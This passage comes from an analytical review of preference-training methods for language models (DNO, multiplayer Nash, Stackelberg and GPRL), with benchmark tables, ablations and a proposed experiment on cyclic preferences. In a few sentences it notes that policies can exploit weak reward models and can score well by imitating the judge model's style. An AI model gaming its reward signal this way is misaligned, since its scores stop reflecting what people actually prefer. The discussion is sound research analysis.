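By the third round, the small model had overtaken one almost nine times its size and nearly matched GPT-4o, winning 388 comparisons and losing 416. Mistral 7B also improved, from 6.8% to 18.4%, though its average answer grew from 1,375 to 7,506 characters. A full run took 35 to 45 hours on four A100 processors and used about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o.

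GPT-4o wrote the teacher's answers, rated the candidates, served as the opponent and judged the results, so a model could score well by learning to write like GPT-4o. When Tsai and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B as the rater instead, the length-controlled gain shrank from 13.6 points to 8.4, although the raw win rate hardly changed (47.5% against 48.3%). Perhaps GPT-4o's ratings are more accurate, or they are biased toward its own style. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because GPT-4o still judged the results.

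They also removed parts of the method one at a time, in a separate set of runs.

| Version of DNO | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| No teacher answers | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| Teacher's answer always marked as better | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that the teacher's answer wins | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
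| No pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

Removing the teacher's answers lowered the score by 6.9 points on the length-controlled measure but by only 0.9 on the raw one, which is well within sampling error. The length adjustment therefore accounts for most of the apparent loss. Surprisingly, it raises the score of the full version, whose answers are the longest in the table, and lowers the score of the version without teacher answers. Tsai and colleagues caution that they haven't validated the adjustment for answers this long, so it is hard to say how much the teacher's answers help.

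(The version without earlier pairs also started from a different checkpoint. Compared with a full run from that checkpoint, it lost 9.9 points on the length-controlled measure and 3.5 on the raw one.)

Each configuration ran only once, and there are signs that this matters. Another run with the same minimum rating gap as the full version, but different training scripts and a cap on training steps, scored 37.7% instead of 43.9%. That difference is nearly as large as the effect of removing the teacher. Switching between two learning rates changed win rates against an older GPT-4 by 5 to 10 points. The team's versions of online DPO and SPPO (a regression-based relative of SPO) finished below the untrained model, and Tsai and colleagues sensibly draw no conclusions about those methods.

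Better controls would make the gains more credible, but the gains still wouldn't be evidence for general preferences, because practical DNO is a form of iterative DPO whose ratings can't represent cyclic preferences. Tsai and colleagues suggest testing whether the fresh answers helped by training ordinary DPO on the first round's pairs for the same number of updates, but they did not run this test.

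### Changing the opponent

In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma-2-9B-it against a weighted mixture of its earlier versions instead of a single opponent. GPT-5-mini judged the results on AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
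| Before preference training | 50.2% | 45.0% | 6.49 |
| DPO | 54.4% | 45.6% | 6.87 |
| SimPO | 55.2% | 45.0% | 6.87 |
| SPPO | 56.0% | 43.9% | 6.86 |
| INPO | 56.1% | 48.0% | 6.95 |
| Multiplayer | 57.3% | 52.3% | 7.03 |

On AlpacaEval, moving from no preference training to DPO improved the score more than moving from DPO to the multiplayer method. The multiplayer method's 4.2-point lead over INPO on Arena-Hard is more impressive, but it can't come from dropping the assumption that preferences are transitive. The preference signal came from ArmoRM, which Huang and colleagues list among the reward models whose final decisions rest on scalar scores, so the policy had no preference cycles to learn from. The lead may reflect steadier training against several opponents, which would be useful.

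A second version trained three policies against one another, each with a different reward model. They scored between 56.0% and 59.6% on AlpacaEval and between 50.3% and 51.2% on Arena-Hard. The three reward models can rank responses differently, but each policy still learned from only one of them. Wu and colleagues also report that the single-reward version solved one of 30 problems (3.33%) on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, while the other five methods in the table scored zero.

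In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) used a preference model that allows cycles. They fitted it to HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings of about 11,800 dialogues. They then trained a language model with half a billion parameters separately with RLOO (which represents ordinary RLHF), Nash-MD and their own Stackelberg method, in which a leader writes an answer and a follower revises it. They gave each algorithm the same number of training steps and tuned its learning rate and KL penalty.

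Nash-MD's answers beat RLOO's in 60.7% of comparisons, and the Stackelberg leader tied with Nash-MD. The follower beat Nash-MD in 59.4% of comparisons, but it has to generate a second answer. When Nash-MD and RLOO were asked to improve their own answers, their revisions beat their first attempts only 49.3% and 40.3% of the time, respectively, so training a model to revise seems to matter.

The lead over RLOO is harder to interpret, because the answers were scored by the same preference model that Nash-MD and the Stackelberg method train directly against. Their high scores show that they optimise that model's scores well, but not necessarily that people prefer their answers.

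At 8 billion parameters, the results from an outside judge were more mixed. The table compares the Stackelberg policies with a DPO model trained from the same checkpoint on the same prompts.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 8.8% | 14.3% | 67.5% |
| DPO | 33.4% | 40.2% | 75.2% |
| Stackelberg leader | 35.0% | 25.6% | 71.7% |
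| Stackelberg follower | 44.6% | 34.5% | 61.9% |

DPO beat both before the adjustment for length. It also followed explicit instructions better, while the follower did worse than the untrained checkpoint. But DPO had answers and feedback from stronger models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective either.

### The largest gain

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) report the most striking result in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO to train Llama 3 8B against either a Bradley-Terry reward model or the vector reward model of Zhang and colleagues. Both reward models had 8 billion parameters and learned from the same preference data, and both policies were trained on the same prompts. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, the length-controlled win rate was 41.9% for the Bradley-Terry policy and 56.5% for the general-preference policy. The general-preference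 policy's answers were also about 15% shorter, so verbosity can't explain its lead.

Their method, GPRL, does more than swap the reward model. The vectors consist of two-dimensional blocks, and GPRL calculates how well each answer does against the rest of its group within each block. It normalises every block separately before adding them:

A_i = Σ_l (ŝ_{i,l} − μ_l)/σ_l,

where ŝ_{i,l} is answer i's average score in block l, and μ_l and σ_l are the group's mean and standard deviation in that block. An answer with normalised scores of 2, −0.8 and −0.8 gets 0.4, while one with 0.5 in every block gets 1.5. Training thus favours balanced answers over ones that excel in a single respect. GPRL also has a controller that watches for one block coming to dominate the variation between answers. When that happens, it gives the block less weight and raises the KL penalty.

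Umer and colleagues tested versions with parts of the method missing, which help to show where the 14.6 points came from.

| Reward and training method | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry with GRPO | 41.9% | 1,893 |
| General preferences, one block | 44.2% | 1,738 |
| General preferences, two blocks | 51.9% | 1,671 |
| Three blocks, normalised together | 52.3% | 2,104 |
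| Three blocks, no controller | 52.8% | 1,742 |
| Three blocks, full method | 56.5% | 1,600 |

They treat the one-block version as equivalent to a scalar reward. But a single block can already represent a cycle, as shown earlier, and this version gained only 2.3 points over Bradley-Terry. (The gain is 1.0 if one uses the 43.2% that the appendix gives for the same baseline.)

Most of the improvement came with more blocks. More blocks can represent more complicated preferences, including a cycle and an answer that beats every member of it, so intransitivity may still play some part. But they also let training balance several qualities. GDPO does something similar with ordinary scalar rewards, normalising each before adding them. The comparison lacks a reward model with three scalar outputs and the same normalisation and controller. If that model also reached 56%, the benefit would have come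 from measuring several qualities, each of which could be scored on its own scale.

The timing of the comparison also favours GPRL. Umer and colleagues report every policy's score after three passes through the data, but the Bradley-Terry policy had peaked earlier, and they don't give its peak score. Without the controller, GPRL fell from 55.9% after two passes to 47.8% after five, so the choice of when to stop can change the score by eight points. A developer would normally keep the best checkpoint, and comparing the best checkpoints would probably narrow the gap.

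The controller acts only when a measure of drift exceeds a threshold. The policy scored 55.6% with a threshold of 0.4 and 52.8% with no controller. Yet drift in the uncontrolled run was only 0.11 at the end. Unless it had exceeded 0.4 earlier, a controller with that threshold would never have acted, and the 2.8-point difference between the runs would be noise.

A 14-point lead is too large to dismiss as noise of that size, but it may depend on the starting model. Starting from Gemma-2-9B-it, GPRL reached 74.3%. For the same model, Umer and colleagues cite a published result of 72.4% for SimPO, which assumes a single scale and was trained on pairs that ArmoRM had labelled.

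### Changing only the preference model

To isolate the effect of assuming transitivity, a researcher can keep the optimiser and the data and replace only the preference model. Umer and colleagues report four such comparisons between a Bradley-Terry model and a vector model, and Huang and colleagues report two. The optimisers are SPPO, which fits changes in an answer's log-probability to its win rate, and GPO, a version by Zhang and colleagues that uses average log-odds instead. The figures are win rates on AlpacaEval after three rounds.

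| Study | Preference model size and optimiser | Length-controlled: Bradley-Terry | Length-controlled: general | Raw: Bradley-Terry | Raw: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umer and colleagues | 2B, SPPO | 40.0% | 36.1% | 42.1% | 45.6% |
| Umer and colleagues | 2B, GPO | 42.2% | 37.7% | 44.2% | 48.3% |
| Umer and colleagues | 8B, SPPO | 42.6% | 39.5% | 40.9% | 41.6% |
| Umer and colleagues | 8B, GPO | 40.4% | 39.0% | 38.6% | 41.5% |
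| Huang and colleagues | 2B, SPPO | 40.1% | 40.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |
| Huang and colleagues | 8B, SPPO | 40.6% | 41.1% | 44.0% | 45.4% |

The general model improved the raw win rate and produced longer answers in all six comparisons. Once the benchmark adjusts for length, the general model loses four and barely wins the other two. This is the most direct evidence so far, and it gives little support to the idea that dropping transitivity improves ordinary chat.

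Huang and colleagues' results also show how much a policy can improve with a Bradley-Terry model. Their starting model scored 33.1%. Self-play with a Bradley-Terry model added about 7 points, and switching to the general preference model added at most another 0.6. On Arena-Hard, the switch raised the score by 1.2 points with the smaller preference model and lowered it by 2.5 with the larger one. On MT-Bench, it lowered the score with both.

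Their hybrid model, which combines an ordinary score with vectors for the cyclic part, did better. Under SPPO it beat Bradley-Terry by 2.9 points with the smaller model and 0.1 with the larger. The best AlpacaEval results came from changing the balance between its two parts from round to round:

s_t = (1 + λ/√t) · s_T + (1 − λ/√t) · s_C.

Here s_T is the difference in scores, s_C is the cyclic part, t is the round and λ sets the strength of the schedule. With λ = 1, which worked best, the weight of the cyclic part rises from 0 in the first round to 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third, while the weight of the score difference falls from 2 to 1.71 and then 1.58. This schedule raised the final win rate from 43.0% to 44.8% with the smaller preference model and from 40.6% to 41.9% with the larger. Reversing the schedule, so that the cyclic part dominated from the start, lowered the win rate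 with the larger model to 38.7%.

So the policy did best when the cyclic part counted for less. The first round is especially informative because, under the formula, its reward contains no cyclic part. Huang and colleagues evaluated that round on three benchmarks with both sizes of preference model, and in four of the six cases its policy beat the one trained on the full hybrid. Some of this may be noise, and doubling the score also makes the predicted preferences more extreme.

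The vectors may carry some of the ranking too, as noted earlier, so the two parts aren't perfectly separate.

Huang and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o-mini, more carefully than most. A human annotator compared 500 pairs of answers and agreed with it on 442. Two other judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, also ranked the scheduled hybrid first, the general model second and Bradley-Terry third. The general model beat Bradley-Terry by 0.5 points under GPT-4.1 and 1.8 under GPT-5-mini. These checks make the judge more credible, but one person's judgments on 500 pairs can't establish which training method people prefer.

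The policies in all these recent studies have 9 billion parameters or fewer, and results could differ in either direction for larger ones. NVIDIA found that more capable policies exploit weak reward models more often. A richer preference model might therefore be more valuable for these policies, or it might just give them more to exploit. Cohere's Command A is much larger, but its results don't isolate the effect of SRPO.

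### What the benchmarks could miss

Advocates of general preferences can reasonably reply that these benchmarks hardly test the cases a Nash policy is meant to handle. If strong preference cycles affect 5% of prompts and a Nash policy gains 10 points on those, its overall score rises by only half a point. On AlpacaEval, 5% is about 40 prompts, and the half-point gain would be well below the raw win rate's standard error of around 1.8 points.

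Testing against a fixed reference model can also undervalue the Nash policy, because it measures how often a policy beats one opponent, while the Nash policy protects against all of them. Suppose that in the 0.7 cycle, where C beats A, the reference always answers A. A policy that always answers C wins 70% of the time and the Nash policy wins 50%, even though B would beat the always-C policy 70% of the time.

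Some evaluations also remove the variety that a Nash policy provides. Tsai and colleagues generated answers at a temperature of 0.001, at which a model almost always picks the most probable next token. If a policy divides its probability among several good answers, the judge evaluates only one of them.

Averaging over people can also hide the benefit. In the Condorcet example, always answering A gives one group its first choice every time, while choosing at random gives each of the three groups its first choice a third of the time. A survey that shows each person one answer would measure the same average satisfaction for both policies. The policies differ when people can ask again, because always answering A still gives only 33% of users their favourite. Pásztor and colleagues calculate that random choice gives a user their favourite at least once in 56% of cases after two attempts and 70%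 after three. Their follower, which moves around the cycle, reaches 67% after two attempts and 100% after three.

These calculations assume ideal policies, and they are a little unfair to scalar rewards. When all three answers have the same score, the KL-penalised optimum is the reference model, which may already vary its answers. A developer can also get variety by training less or sampling at a higher temperature, so a Nash policy should be compared with a scalar-trained policy whose answers vary about as much.

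Huang and colleagues tested cycles directly, using artificial preferences. For each prompt, they took three answers and judged each pair on a different quality to create a cycle, then added a fourth answer that beat the other three. Their hybrid model learned this pattern faster and more accurately than a vector-only model. But the experiment tested only the preference model, and a policy trained with it may not benefit from everything it can represent.

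### An experiment that could decide the matter

A better experiment would begin by finding prompts with cycles. Researchers could sample eight good answers to each of several thousand prompts, use a language model to look for likely cycles, and have people compare all 28 pairs of answers for the prompts it flags. They should show each pair in both orders and record who made each choice. They would also need similar prompts without cycles as a control.

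They would then fit one pairwise judge to the human choices and use it to train three policies from the same starting model:

- **Fixed scores:** a Bradley-Terry model learns once from the judge's comparisons of the starting model's answers.
- **Refreshed scores:** the researchers regularly refit the Bradley-Terry model to comparisons of the current policy's answers.
- **Win rates:** each answer's reward is its average probability of beating the others in its group.

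All three would use GRPO with the same prompts, group size, total compute and limit on KL distance. Comparing fixed scores with refreshed scores would show the value of keeping the reward up to date. Comparing refreshed scores with win rates would show whether dropping the single scale adds anything. Aggarwal and colleagues came close to part of this design when they had one small judge score answers singly and in pairs, but they didn't separate prompts with cycles from the rest.

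Researchers could run a cheaper version of the experiment by training Huang and colleagues' hybrid twice, once with the cyclic part on and once with it off. They would need to keep the weight on the ordinary score the same in both runs.

The main measure should be how often each policy loses to its strongest challenger. In the 0.7 cycle, that challenger wins 70% of the time against a policy that gives only one answer and 50% against an even mixture. For a real model, the researchers could search a large pool of answers for the one that beats the policy most often. They should also measure how well each policy serves each group of raters, and how often a rater likes at least one of three sampled answers.

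People should make the final comparisons, at least on the prompts with cycles, and any automatic judge should come from a different family than the training judge. The answers should be similar in length, and the researchers should use the same rule to pick each policy's best checkpoint. Detecting a 2-point difference in win rate with 80% probability takes roughly 10,000 independent comparisons per policy. More comparisons wouldn't remove the variation between training runs, so each method also needs several runs. Ideally, these would cover two model sizes, one well above 9 billion parameters.

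If win rates beat refreshed scores on prompts with cyclic preferences and tied elsewhere, the gain would probably come from dropping transitivity. If they led equally on both kinds of prompt, that would suggest another cause, such as a less noisy reward. If refreshed scores did just as well on all prompts, developers could keep their scalar reward models and update them more often.
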